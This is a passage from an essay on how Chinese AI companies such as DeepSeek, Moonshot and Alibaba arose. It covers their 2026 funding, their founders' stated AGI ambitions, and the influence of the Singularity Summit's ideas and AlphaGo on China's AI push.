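China offers a partial test, because its AI companies developed without the Summit or its donors. 吴 (2026), in *上半年，VC们的钱一半投向了AI，光这30家公司就融了超1700亿元*, reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 300 billion yuan, about $45 billion, in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot raised about 30% of that. DeepSeek raised 51 billion yuan in its first outside round. Until then, High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded the company.

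Chinese founders talk about AGI as freely as American ones. Liang told a Chinese business publication in 2023 that curiosity was a large part of why DeepSeek pursued it. A year later he said it might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also named AGI as his goal. Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and only a starting point. He said the final goal was a superintelligence that improves itself, which he thought could solve medical problems and even make interstellar travel possible.

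Wu's speech closely resembled a Singularity Summit talk, which suggests that the movement's ideas spread much further than its money. Those ideas probably arrived with the technology. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia AI chips by 2021, before ChatGPT but after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 what a very large language model could do.

DeepMind also had an influence in China. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". But Chinese companies had started spending before that. When Hinton auctioned his three-person start-up in December 2012, the Chinese search company Baidu bid against Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind had the least money and dropped out early.
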